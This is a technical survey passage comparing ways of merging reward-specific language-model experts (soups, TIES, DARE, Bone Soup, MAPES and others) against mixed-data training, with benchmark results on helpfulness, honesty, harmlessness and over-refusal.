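The soup beats the random choice every time, so Hypothesis 1 holds. But with ten rewards, it keeps only a fifth of the experts' gains, even though none of the rewards conflict.

A developer could avoid this dilution by adding the experts' changes in full, instead of making the coefficients sum to one. Every reward in the example would then reach 1. But if two rewards were identical, adding the same change twice would overshoot the peak by as much as the starting model fell short of it, and the reward would drop back to 0. Addition therefore works for unrelated rewards but not for identical ones, which should be averaged, and most real values are somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues added five experts' changes at 0.6 of their size, which is a compromise between averaging and full addition.

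### Trimming changes and resolving signs

Some merging methods decide separately for each weight how to combine the experts. The best known comes from *TIES-Merging* (2023). As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) explains, TIES targets two sources of interference: the noise that fine-tuning leaves in the weights, and experts that move the same weight in opposite directions. It has three steps:

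1. Set the smallest changes in each expert to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, ignoring the rest.

Let $\hat\tau_i$ be what remains of expert $i$'s change to a given weight after trimming, and let $A$ be the set of experts whose change has the winning sign. The merged weight is

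$$\theta_{\text{ref}} + s\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\hat\tau_i,$$

where the developer chooses the scaling factor $s$. If three experts change a weight by +0.50, −0.40 and +0.02, a plain average changes it by +0.04. TIES trims the +0.02, finds that the total is positive, and keeps only the +0.50.

With $s=1$, this gives the right answer for both identical and unrelated rewards. Identical changes average to themselves, and a change that only one expert makes is kept in full. TIES is less suited to a real conflict of values. In the example, the second expert's change is almost as large as the first's but has no effect on the result.

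The formula also has no merging coefficients for the user to adjust. A developer can multiply each expert's changes by a coefficient before comparing the signs, but then a slight shift in preference can flip the winning sign and make the weight jump, whereas in a soup it moves smoothly.

DARE sets a random share of each expert's changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of the changes from each of two experts, their remaining changes overlap on only about 1% of the weights. The expected change to every weight stays the same, so DARE makes collisions rarer but does not resolve them. Developers often combine it with TIES, which resolves the remaining collisions.

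### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on three common goals for an assistant: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used DPO to train five experts on ten preference datasets. Three experts each covered one goal, a fourth covered helpfulness and honesty, and a fifth covered helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues merged the experts with 12 methods that need no further training.

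The alternative was to train a single model on a mixture of all the data, with the mixture chosen in one of three ways: setting the proportions by hand, selecting examples with the reward model ArmoRM, or filtering with Hummer, which measures how much preference datasets conflict.

The table shows the average relative gain over the starting model across the three goals:

| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
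|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, proportions set by hand | +3.85% | +0.18% |
| Mixed data, selected with ArmoRM | +7.68% | +1.21% |
| Mixed data, filtered with Hummer | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| DARE | +6.16% | +0.56% |
| DARE with TIES | +5.10% | +1.58% |
| TSVM | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

The soup beat two of the three data mixtures on Llama-3 and none on Mistral. TIES and DARE did worse than the soup on Llama-3 and better on Mistral, so these results don't favor them over the soup in general. Yang and colleagues also found that the results of methods based on random dropping, such as DARE, varied with the random seed and were sensitive to how many changes the methods removed.

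Only TSVM and RESM beat every data mixture on both models. TSVM breaks each expert's change to a weight matrix into separate directions, keeps the strongest ones, and adjusts them so that directions from different experts overlap less. RESM, which Yang and colleagues designed, also varies from layer to layer how many directions it keeps and how much each expert contributes.

The harmlessness score is the average of SaladBench, which measures how often replies are safe, and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses too much. Llama-3 began with only 27.0 on OR-Bench. The soup raised this to 50.1 and RESM to 69.3, while SaladBench scores fell slightly, from 91.2 to 90.9 and 89.9 respectively. Harmlessness accounts for two thirds of the soup's overall gain and over three quarters of RESM's, and all of the harmlessness gain comes from refusing less. Mistral began at 74.7 on OR-Bench and had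 less room to improve, which probably explains much of the difference between the two columns.

On Llama-3, one of the five experts, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, did as well as the soup, gaining 9.68% by itself. On Mistral, the expert trained the same way lost 2.35% overall because its honesty score fell by almost a fifth, while the soup's honesty score fell by only 2.35%. Averaging therefore protected somewhat against a bad expert but didn't improve on the best one.

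Training on several datasets in turn was also competitive with souping. After three rounds of DPO on different goals, the Llama-3 model had gained 12.21%, compared with 10.01% for a soup in the same setting. On Mistral, the two methods were almost equal.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. The separate tests suggest a more specific problem, which is that honesty training made Mistral more cautious in general. Mistral gave more safe replies, which raised its SaladBench score from 78.1 to 84.0, but it also refused more harmless requests, which cut its OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 60.8. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by about three points but had almost no effect on Llama-3's.

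They also report that helpfulness training improves scores on all three goals. This was true of Llama-3, but Mistral's honesty score dropped from 62.2 to 60.6. The honesty test had 500 prompts, so the drop amounts to about eight answers and could be chance.

### Predicting which values conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to predict before training whether two values conflict, both of which take little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in the data for which the two objectives favour different responses. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores. To measure it, the starting model answers 400 prompts and a reward model scores every answer on both objectives. A high correlation means that answers scoring well on one objective also tend to score well on the other.

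They then used a two-objective variant of DPO to train models of seven billion parameters at various weightings, and checked whether both objectives improved. Helpfulness was always one of the two:

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
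| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictors worked well for the first five rows, which come from HelpSteer, a dataset that people scored. They seemed to fail for the last three, which come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored. In those three rows, the high correlations suggested that one model could serve both objectives, but performance on the second objective got worse at every weighting.

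Much of this failure came from how the models generated text. Many of the UltraFeedback models produced long, repetitive answers, with average lengths of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The averages for honesty and instruction-following were now above the starting model's at every weighting, as expected from the correlations, but truthfulness remained below. The reward model may simply give repetitive answers lower scores, so an independent judge would have to confirm that the new answers were better.

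Tsoi and Dönmez recommend offering an adjustable trade-off only for objectives that really compete. If correctness and helpfulness rise together, one well-trained model can serve everyone. This is a problem for rewarded soups because, on Ramé and colleagues' evidence, they compare best with mixed-reward training when the rewards are similar, which is also when users least need a choice. The two predictors might help a developer decide when to try a soup, but nobody has checked whether they predict a soup's quality. The predictors also need more testing, since the evidence for them comes from seven pairs of objectives with one training run per weighting.

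Their merging experiment used two objectives that do conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness, with data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaging neighbouring models came closest to direct training overall, but the results differed widely at 90% helpfulness. There, the averaged model was more helpful than the directly trained one, scoring 6.81 against 4.75, and slightly more harmful, scoring 12.42 against 11.97.

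Averaging the neighbouring models was unlikely to match that direct model. Every average in the experiment scored between the two models that went into it, and these neighbours scored 5.80 and 8.48 for helpfulness, both above the direct model's score. Oddly, the model trained with 90% of the weight on helpfulness was less helpful than the one trained with 80%, so chance may explain much of the gap.

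### Does the ceiling come from the data?

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts in the training data, and that merging can only produce a compromise within the limits these prompts set. Most preference datasets contain prompts with a single aim, such as testing whether the model can help with an ordinary question or whether it refuses a dangerous one.

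To support this, Huang and colleagues sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt. On the safety prompts, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and more sampling did not make high scores more common. They then trained models with DPO on pairs from these samples. When they trained on safety and helpfulness data together, over 99% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. But its win rate for helpfulness stayed at 53% to 54% for all three sample sizes, compared with 68% when they trained on helpfulness alone.

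Their method, MORA, uses a language model to fuse a safety prompt with a request that has a complementary aim. The policy answers the fused prompt several times, and MORA keeps prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the most helpful safe answer to the least helpful unsafe one. Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 examples of this kind. The results for Llama-3 were:

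| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Soup of DPO experts | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO on selected responses (RSDPO-W) | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA also scored higher than the soup when truthfulness was added as a third goal and models were trained on the goals in sequence. With UltraFeedback data, MORA reached 99.7% for harmlessness, 76.6% for helpfulness and 72.5% for truthfulness, while the soup reached 56.2%, 60.0% and 64.6%.

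These large differences suggest that better data can matter more than the choice between merging and mixing. They are weaker evidence for the explanation about prompts, because RSDPO-W, which chose better response pairs without fusing any prompts, achieved nearly all of MORA's gain in harmlessness. The clearest benefit of fused prompts is the extra nine points of helpfulness.

The tests also contain little real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. AdvBench, the harmlessness test, consists of harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, the helpfulness test, consists of ordinary ones. A model could get top marks on both by refusing every AdvBench request and answering every AlpacaEval request, so a trade-off between the scores mainly reflects a failure to tell the two kinds of request apart. Better data can fix that failure, but it cannot remove the conflict in requests like the *Safe RLHF*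 example about becoming a serial killer, where a more complete answer is also more dangerous.

The argument still points to a weakness in how developers usually train experts for soups. If one expert sees only requests to answer and the other only requests to refuse, neither learns to find the safe, useful part of a mixed request. The best policy for a mixture of rewards favours a compromise only if both experts give it a reasonable probability. Training both experts on fused prompts might therefore improve a soup, but the soups in this comparison used the original data, so this remains untested.

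### How many objectives

Most experiments with soups combine two objectives. Jang and colleagues averaged three experts at a time, Yang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each covered three objectives, and Ramé and colleagues used up to five rewards. Shen and colleagues combined the most objectives, 29, in their soups for summarising radiology reports.

Several rewards can measure much the same value. Ramé and colleagues' captioning soups did well on more metrics with each expert they added, but their rewards were closely related, which is the easiest case for averaging. In image generation, soups beat mixed-reward training with two rewards but lost to it with three. The third reward also conflicted with the other two, so the loss could be due to the conflict, the larger number of rewards, or both.

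The decline is clearer when the merged models were trained on different tasks. Ilharco and colleagues' merged image classifiers lost much more accuracy with eight tasks than with two. But these tasks had correct answers, and a loss of accuracy may not imply a similar loss of reward.

Yang and colleagues used TSVM to merge 3, 6, 9 and 12 models, with one to four versions of the expert for each of the same three goals. They compared the results with and without a step that masks unusually large changes to the weights. Masking helped more as the number of models rose, which they take as a sign that noise from the preference data builds up. The experiment shows a drawback of merging more models, but it doesn't test the effect of adding more goals.

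With 29 unrelated rewards, the quadratic approximation predicts that an equal soup would keep only about 7% of each expert's gain. Shen and colleagues' results look worse than that. Their personalised soups won more often against the equal average of all the radiology experts than against the original model, which suggests that the average was worse than the original. Dilution alone would leave the average close to the original model, so the experts probably also interfered with one another.

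Having many experts is less of a problem if each user needs only a few of them. Jang and colleagues could add new styles without reducing each expert's weight in a soup, because each soup still averaged only three experts.

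## Training the models so that they merge better, and choosing the coefficients

A plain soup can fall short because its coefficients are wrong, or because no average of its experts comes close to the best model. In a two-reward example that Xie and colleagues constructed, a better coefficient alone would have closed over 70% of the gap. The rest would have remained because the soup had to lie on the line between the two experts. Developers can therefore change what the experts learn, look for better coefficients, or both.

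### Bone Soup

In Bone Soup, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, every model trains on a mixture of all the rewards, with a different reward leading each mixture. Let $b$ be the leading reward's share and $n$ the number of rewards. The other rewards split the remainder equally, so each gets

$$c = \frac{1-b}{n-1}.$$

With three rewards and $b=0.6$, the first model trains on $0.6R_1+0.2R_2+0.2R_3$. The shares form a matrix in which column $i$ holds the reward weights for model $i$:

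$$B = \begin{pmatrix} b & c & \cdots & c\\ c & b & \cdots & c\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ c & c & \cdots & b\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a user with preference weights $\mu$, the developer looks for merging coefficients that combine the training mixtures into exactly those weights. This means solving $\mu = B\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = B^{-1}\mu$. For this matrix the solution is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu_i - c}{b-c}.$$

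When $b=1$, $\lambda=\mu$ and Bone Soup reduces to a plain soup. When $b$ is smaller, any reward that the user weights below $c$ gets a negative coefficient, which moves the merged model away from the model trained with the most weight on that reward. Bone Soup can therefore reach points beyond the trained models as well as between them.

If $b$ is too close to $1/n$, the models are nearly identical and the coefficients become very large. With two rewards and $b=0.6$, the coefficients for a user who cares about only one reward are 3 and −2, which magnify chance differences between the two training runs. Xie and colleagues tried values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, trained each version for 20% of the usual steps, and kept the value with the best hypervolume.

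### The two-reward example, continued

In the earlier example, the experts were at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the best model for a user who cares equally about both rewards was at $(2,-0.6)$, with a score of −2.6. With $b=0.6$, the mixtures are 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6. Training on them gives models at about $(1.8,-0.455)$ and $(2.2,-0.714)$. Their average is about $(2,-0.584)$, which scores −2.601, almost the same as the best model.

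Xie and colleagues also consider a user with preference weights of 0.4 and 0.6. These match one of the training mixtures, so the model trained on that mixture is already the best one for this user. Both cases favour Bone Soup, because the users' preferences lie within the range of the two mixtures. The same calculation for users outside that range is less flattering. The table also includes a soup of three models, the two original experts and one trained on an equal mix of the rewards. Higher scores are better:

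| User's weight on the first reward | Plain soup, $\lambda=\mu$ | Plain soup, best $\lambda$ | Bone Soup, $b=0.6$ | Plain soup plus a mixed-reward model, best $\lambda$ | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.219 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −2.857 | −2.601 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.8 | −2.816 | −2.462 | −2.301 | −2.281 | −2.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.874 | 0 | 0 |

Bone Soup does better than a plain soup for users with mixed preferences, but worse for users who care about only one reward, because none of its models is trained purely on that reward. The three-model soup does at least as well as Bone Soup in every row, but needs a third training run and a search for the coefficients. Ramé and colleagues tried a similar soup on image captioning, where adding a mixed-reward model moved the soups' front outwards. Adding such a model is the simplest way to improve a plain soup, since the developer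 keeps the original experts and can stop adding models at any point.

### Bone Soup's scores

Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soup with plain soups on LLaMA-2 7B, using one pair of rewards at a time. The hypervolumes are as follows, and higher is better:

| Rewards | Plain soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general preference (Reddit summaries) | 0.61 | 1.12 |

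On a question-answering task with the smaller T5-Large, Bone Soup also led on all three pairs of rewards, by 0.35 to 0.28, 0.86 to 0.82 and 0.20 to 0.17. It still led on this task when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds.

These gains are too large to dismiss, but they may not come entirely from better merging. After averaging, Xie and colleagues apply an extrapolation step, which pushes the merged weights $\bar\theta$ further from the reference policy:

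$$\bar\theta + \alpha\,(\bar\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Bone Soup paper chooses $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5 on validation data. In its test on helpfulness and harmlessness, this step improves Bone Soup's front, but the paper does not report applying it to the plain soups. A plain soup might also gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, and hypervolume does not penalize that distance.

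The models in the plain soups may also have been undertrained. On the question-answering task, training for factuality alone quickly raised the KL divergence to a preset limit, which stopped the run early. Training on a mixture of rewards was steadier, and the resulting model scored higher even on factuality. This explains why the experiment did not show the two-weight example's losses for users who care about only one reward. That example assumes each expert is the best possible on its own reward, but here the extrapolated Bone Soups beat the experts on their own rewards. A developer whose single-reward runs are stable might see a smaller benefit.

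Xie and colleagues also replaced their matrix with eight random ones that still gave each model one leading reward. All eight ranked above plain soups on every pair of question-answering rewards, and the best came close to Bone Soup's average rank, so the exact shares seem to matter little. Solving for the coefficients matters more, since keeping the Bone Soup models but setting the merging coefficients equal to the preference weights ($\lambda=\mu$) sometimes gave worse results than plain soups. With two rewards and $b=0.6$, copying the weights this way can only produce mixtures between 40/60 and 60/40, however extreme the user's preferences are.

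Xie and colleagues scored the outputs with reward models and, for factuality and relevance, also with GPT-4, whose judgments favored Bone Soup. They did no human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would notice the difference between the two kinds of soup.

### Alternating training and merging

Another way to stop experts drifting apart is to merge them repeatedly during training. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, call this IterativeRS. Each expert trains on its own reward for $m$ steps. The developer then averages the experts' weights, restarts every expert from the average, and repeats the cycle.

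The number $m$ connects soups to mixed-reward training. If the experts merge only once, at the end, the result is an ordinary soup. If they merge after every step, the result is mixed-reward training. To see why, let all the experts start a step at $\rho$, let $\eta$ be the learning rate and let $L_i$ be the loss for reward $i$. Since the preference weights sum to one, the average after one gradient step is

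$$\sum_i \mu_i\big(\rho-\eta\nabla L_i(\rho)\big) = \rho-\eta\,\nabla\sum_i\mu_iL_i(\rho),$$

which is a single step on the mixed loss. With more steps between merges, the experts move to different places before averaging, and the equality no longer holds.

Ghari and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the final model can fall short, assuming convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which real networks do not have. One part of the bound grows with $(m-1)^2$ while another can shrink as $m$ rises, so an intermediate value of $m$ could be best, but the bound does not determine which one.

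In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, researchers used IterativeRS to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 160 steps on three equally weighted rewards, merging every 40 steps. The average over the three reward scores and ROUGE was 0.485, compared with 0.473 for a plain soup and 0.453 for mixed-reward training. IterativeRS also had the highest average reward in a test on designing small molecules, at 1.40 against 1.31 for the soup, though its rewards were less evenly balanced across the three goals.

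The improvement on summaries is small, and the developer can no longer choose the preference weights after training, as ordinary soups allow, because every merge uses them. The developer could still vary the coefficients in the last merge, but the experts have trained separately for only $m$ steps since the previous one, so they probably differ too little to offer a wide choice. IterativeRS is therefore better suited to producing one good compromise than an adjustable model.

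### Training on data mixtures

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, combine the two ideas above, mixed training and repeated merging. They work with supervised fine-tuning rather than rewards, and their goals are skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each round has three steps:

1. Train one model per skill from a shared starting point. In the first round, each model sees data for only its own skill.
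2. Merge the models with many different coefficients and test every merged model on all the skills.
3. Use the merged model with the best average as the next starting point, and use the other results to choose a new data mixture for each skill's model.

To choose a mixture in the third step, Kim and colleagues look for the coefficients that give the best score on one skill without letting the others fall below a threshold. They then turn those coefficients into proportions of training data. This assumes that fine-tuning makes small changes, in which case merging models with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 has roughly the same effect as training one model on a 70/30 mixture of their data. Testing a merged model takes much less compute than a training run, so the developer can try many mixtures.

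On Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, this method had a higher average score over five benchmarks than any tested way of merging the single-skill models. It used 0.70 to 0.75 times the training budget needed to train those single-skill models for the full time, not counting the work of testing the merged models.

Kim and colleagues argue that single-skill models merge poorly because they have moved to incompatible regions of weight space. In their clearest example, they merged a mathematics model with a coding model, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from about 85% to below 50% as the coding model's share rose. But the coding model scored only about 54% on that test by itself, so most of the fall would have happened even if averaging had worked perfectly. When each model's training included 30% of the other skill's data, neither model forgot the other skill, and accuracy stayed high for a wide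 range of coefficients.

A second example is harder to explain by forgetting alone. The researchers trained one model to answer briefly and another to reason at length, then merged them, hoping a signal in the prompt would switch between the two styles. But for most coefficients, the merged model's answers were similar in length whatever the signal. Each model had learned only one style, so neither had learned to respond to the signal. When each model's data included 30% of the other style, the merged model could switch. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that should be cautious with some requests and forthcoming with others, although nobody has tested this method on preference training.

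### Merging and then training again

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, keep the experts separate until they have finished training, then repair the merged model. They start from UltraFeedback, which scores each response on instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The method has four stages:

1. Assign each pair of responses to the value on which their scores differ most.
2. Train one low-rank adapter per value with a form of DPO that gives more weight to clear differences.
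3. Merge the adapters with a variant of TIES that sets the proportions separately for every weight.
4. Train the merged model again with DPO, plus a penalty for departing from the experts' combined output probabilities.

In the third stage, Kim and Lee use 128 pairs per value to estimate which direction each weight should move to improve that value. They then count an expert's change to a weight up to twice as much if it agrees strongly with this direction. The estimated directions for the four values were broadly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51, but they disagreed in sign on about 71% of the weights examined, which is interference that a single coefficient per expert cannot resolve.

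The table gives average scores over five preference benchmarks:

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | Equal soup of the experts | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.10 | 39.20 | 43.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.28 | 46.36 | 49.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.26 | 40.17 | 43.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.86 | 44.48 | 46.20 |

The comparison with the soup is uneven, because the soup had no training after the merge and only three quarters as many training updates overall. According to Kim and Lee, ordinary DPO after the merge accounts for most of the recovery, while the penalty adds a smaller gain, mainly in honesty. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by averaging the experts in the usual way and training the result a little longer. Plain soups also beat ordinary DPO on all four models with fewer updates, although sorting the data by value and giving clearer examples more weight may have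 helped too.

### What these methods cost

A plain soup needs one more training run to add a value and none to change the trade-off. The table shows how much of this modularity each method preserves and how much extra training it needs:

| Method | Extra training compared with a plain soup | To add a value | To change the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soup plus mixed-reward models | One run for each added model | Train one expert, and new mixed-reward models if they should cover it | Change the coefficients |
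| Bone Soup | 40% to 60%, to choose $b$ | Retrain every model, since each one uses every reward | Change the coefficients |
| IterativeRS | None, but the experts must train in step | Repeat the training | Repeat the training |
| Mixture-Trained Merging | None, but many merged models to test | Repeat the search and the training | Merge the last round's models again, within a narrower range |
| MAPES | About a third more updates | Sort the data again, train an expert, then merge and retrain | Merge and retrain |

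The figure for Bone Soup assumes three trials of 20% each, though the developer may be able to continue one of them instead of starting again. According to Kim and Lee, MAPES uses 15% to 19% more GPU-hours in total than ordinary DPO.

### Copying the preference weights or searching for better coefficients

Setting $\lambda=\mu$ requires no extra computation to choose the coefficients, and Ramé and colleagues found that it worked well for captions. But *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the best available coefficients on a summary task and found that it lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted reward.

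Searching on validation data avoids this by measuring the soups directly, but it becomes impractical as the number of experts grows. Shen and colleagues trained 29 experts on radiology reports, which can be merged into over 470 million soups if the coefficients vary in steps of 0.1. Kim and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of tests. They test a few merged models, fit a statistical model to the scores, and use its predictions to pick the coefficients most likely to extend the Pareto front.

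Both approaches also require information about the user's preferences. Copying requires numerical preference weights, which few people could supply, and searching requires a way to score every soup as the user would.

### Inferring the coefficients from a user's choices

A user who can't state preference weights can usually say which of two responses is better. Shen and colleagues estimate the weights from such choices. For each pair of responses, they compute the difference on every reward, put the rewards on a common scale, and divide by the largest difference. If $d$ is the resulting list of differences and $w$ the user's unknown preference weights, the model assumes that

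$$P(\text{the user picks the first response}) = \sigma\Big(\frac{w\cdot d}{\tau}\Big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, and $\tau$ measures how erratic the user's choices are. The estimate starts with equal weights on all rewards and wide uncertainty. Each choice makes some weights more plausible and others less, and the average over the plausible weights becomes the soup's coefficients. A user who has made no choices gets an equal average of the experts. In simulations, ten choices were enough to improve on that average in all three tasks tested.

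Simpler estimates often produced models that simulated users preferred, though. With 100 choices, Shen and colleagues compared their method with maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that best fit the choices and ignores the starting assumption. The maximum-likelihood soups won 71.6% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 55.3% on captions and 56.6% on stories, even though their coefficients varied more from one sample of choices to another.

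This is probably because the Bayesian estimate is cautious, which hurts performance when there are many experts. With little evidence, it stays close to an equal average, which was a poor model in radiology. It is also designed to estimate preference weights accurately, and the most accurate weights may not be the best coefficients for a soup.

An estimator that allows negative coefficients did better still, beating the Bayesian one in 75.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries and 84.4% on captions, again with 100 choices. A negative coefficient lets a soup move away from a quality that the user dislikes, which an ordinary average can't do. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative coefficients, though, because this estimator's soups averaged the adapters' full corrections, while the Bayesian soups averaged the two thin matrices in each adapter separately.

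Shen and colleagues adapted that estimator from *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), which learns coefficients while a person uses the system. Chow and colleagues first train between 15 and 32 models, each on a narrow set of preferences, such as those of a highly extraverted user of a sleep coach. They use DPO-style training, so each model implies a reward and no separate reward models are needed. They then look for the combination of implied rewards that best predicts the user's choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient per model, so it is quick to update after each choice.

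On general questions, the result reached 83% of the performance of a model trained by RLHF for the same user. It reached 88% on prompts for image generation and 72% on sleep coaching, with each figure averaged over five simulated users. The result also beat soups of the same kind as *Personalized Soups*, even after the researchers tuned the soups' coefficients. But the better of the researchers' own two versions combines the models' output scores instead of their weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the same coefficients would work in a rewarded soup.

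Chow and colleagues also removed models one at a time to see how many the method needs. Performance fell sharply below about seven models for general questions, five for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. Many of the models in a large collection of narrow experts may therefore be redundant, but the number required depends on how varied the users are.

If no choices are available, a developer can ask a language model to guess the weights from a written description of the user. Shen and colleagues compared this method with their Bayesian soups, which used 100 choices. The Bayesian soups won between 59% and 72% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, depending on the task. Guessing is a reasonable start for a new user, whose later choices could correct the weights.

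### Learning the coefficients by gradient descent

A developer who serves many users can train a small network to turn preference weights into merging coefficients. *RecSoup* (2026) does this for recommender systems, with goals such as accuracy and diversity. It prunes the experts, freezes them, and then trains the small network on a sample of the training data to choose coefficients that minimise the user's weighted loss. The trained network gives coefficients for any preference weights without a search. Its accuracy on chat models is unknown, and the developer would have to retrain it whenever the set of experts changed.

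*CoMerge* (2026) learns the coefficients with DPO, treating an expert's response as the preferred one and a response affected by conflict between the experts as the rejected one. Training only the coefficients takes less compute than updating a whole network. The method is designed to produce one good multi-purpose model, so a developer would need different comparisons to fit the coefficients to an individual's values.

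### Different coefficients for different layers

Every method so far except MAPES can give each expert a single coefficient for the whole network. In the two-weight example, separate coefficients for $x$ and $y$ would have merged the original experts into the best model, without any of Bone Soup's changes to training. A real network has too many weights for this, but one coefficient per layer is a feasible compromise.

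Kong and colleagues let the coefficients depend on the prompt as well. They argue that even when a user weights helpfulness and safety equally, the best mixture may differ between a harmless question and a risky one. At each layer, a small gating network uses the model's current internal representation of the text to produce coefficients for the experts' adapters, and only the gating network needs to be trained.

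They train the gating network by an evolutionary method, starting with 20 or 40 random networks. In each round, they score every network on a fresh sample of prompts, keep the group that together covers the largest hypervolume, and create new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors. After many rounds, the surviving networks offer a range of trade-offs, and each user gets the one with the highest reward under their preference weights.

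The method had the best average weighted reward of any adjustable method tested on all three tasks (safety, summaries and a general assistant), though it trailed mixed-reward training on the assistant task. In a separate test on the safety task, Kong and colleagues replaced the layer-by-layer coefficients with a single set for all layers that still depended on the prompt. The resulting front was one of the two weakest in the test with both LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, so varying the coefficients by layer seems to matter a good deal.

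This flexibility removes the main practical advantage of a soup, which is that only one averaged network has to be stored. Because the coefficients change as the model runs, all the experts' adapters have to stay in memory. The evolutionary search also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate must generate responses in every round. A developer could keep a single merged network by fixing one coefficient per layer for all prompts, but the coefficients would then be the same for harmless and risky questions.

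## Mixing outputs or training one adjustable model instead

A developer with enough memory to hold every expert could also combine the experts' outputs instead of averaging their weights. Alternatively, a developer could train a single model, rather than separate experts, and give it the preference weights as part of its input.

### Combining next-token probabilities

At each step of Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding, every expert reads the prompt $x$ and the response so far, $y_{<t}$, and gives a probability for each possible next token $s$. The method raises each expert's probability to the power of the user's preference weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product:

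$$y_t = \arg\max_{s}\; \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{\mu_i}.$$

All the experts then read the response with the new token added, and the process repeats. Suppose the helpfulness expert gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to starting an answer with "Yes", "It" or "No", and the harmlessness expert gives 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 (the numbers are invented). With equal preference weights the products are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.17, so the answer starts with "It". If the user puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the answer starts with "Yes", whose product is 0.365 compared with 0.35 for "It".

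The rule applies the product formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to one token at a time. Sampling whole responses from that formula would require a normalising constant that sums over every possible response. Shi and colleagues avoid this by looking for a single response, the one that is most likely under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that, for a suitable threshold, this is the response with the largest product. Choosing the best token at each step only approximates that response, and it leaves the method without a sampling distribution. They therefore could not measure the method's KL divergence from the reference policy in the usual way, and they offer sample responses as evidence that it stays close.

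Output mixing takes more memory and computation to run than a soup. At two bytes per weight, three experts with seven billion weights each take up 42 gigabytes, while their soup takes up 14. If the experts are low-rank adapters for the same model, one copy of that model and three small adapters are enough, but generating each token still takes three passes through the network.

In return, the experts need to share only a tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary of tokens that a model reads and writes. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model of seven billion parameters with two chat models of 13 billion, which a soup cannot do because the weight matrices have different sizes. With 75% of the mixing weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 on school mathematics, while the coding model alone scored 41.7 and 33. With equal mixing weights, however, the coding score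 fell to 22.0, below that of every model in the mixture, so a developer has to test the mixing weights, as with a soup.

### Do mixed outputs beat mixed weights?

Shi and colleagues compared output mixing with rewarded soups on an assistant based on LLaMA-2 7B, using PPO experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three rewards, output mixing achieved 12.8% more reward overall than the soup. It also had a better Pareto front than the soups for each pair of rewards. On harmlessness and humour, mixed-reward training did better than output mixing, perhaps because it doesn't depend on the experts being optimal, whereas output mixing's product formula does.

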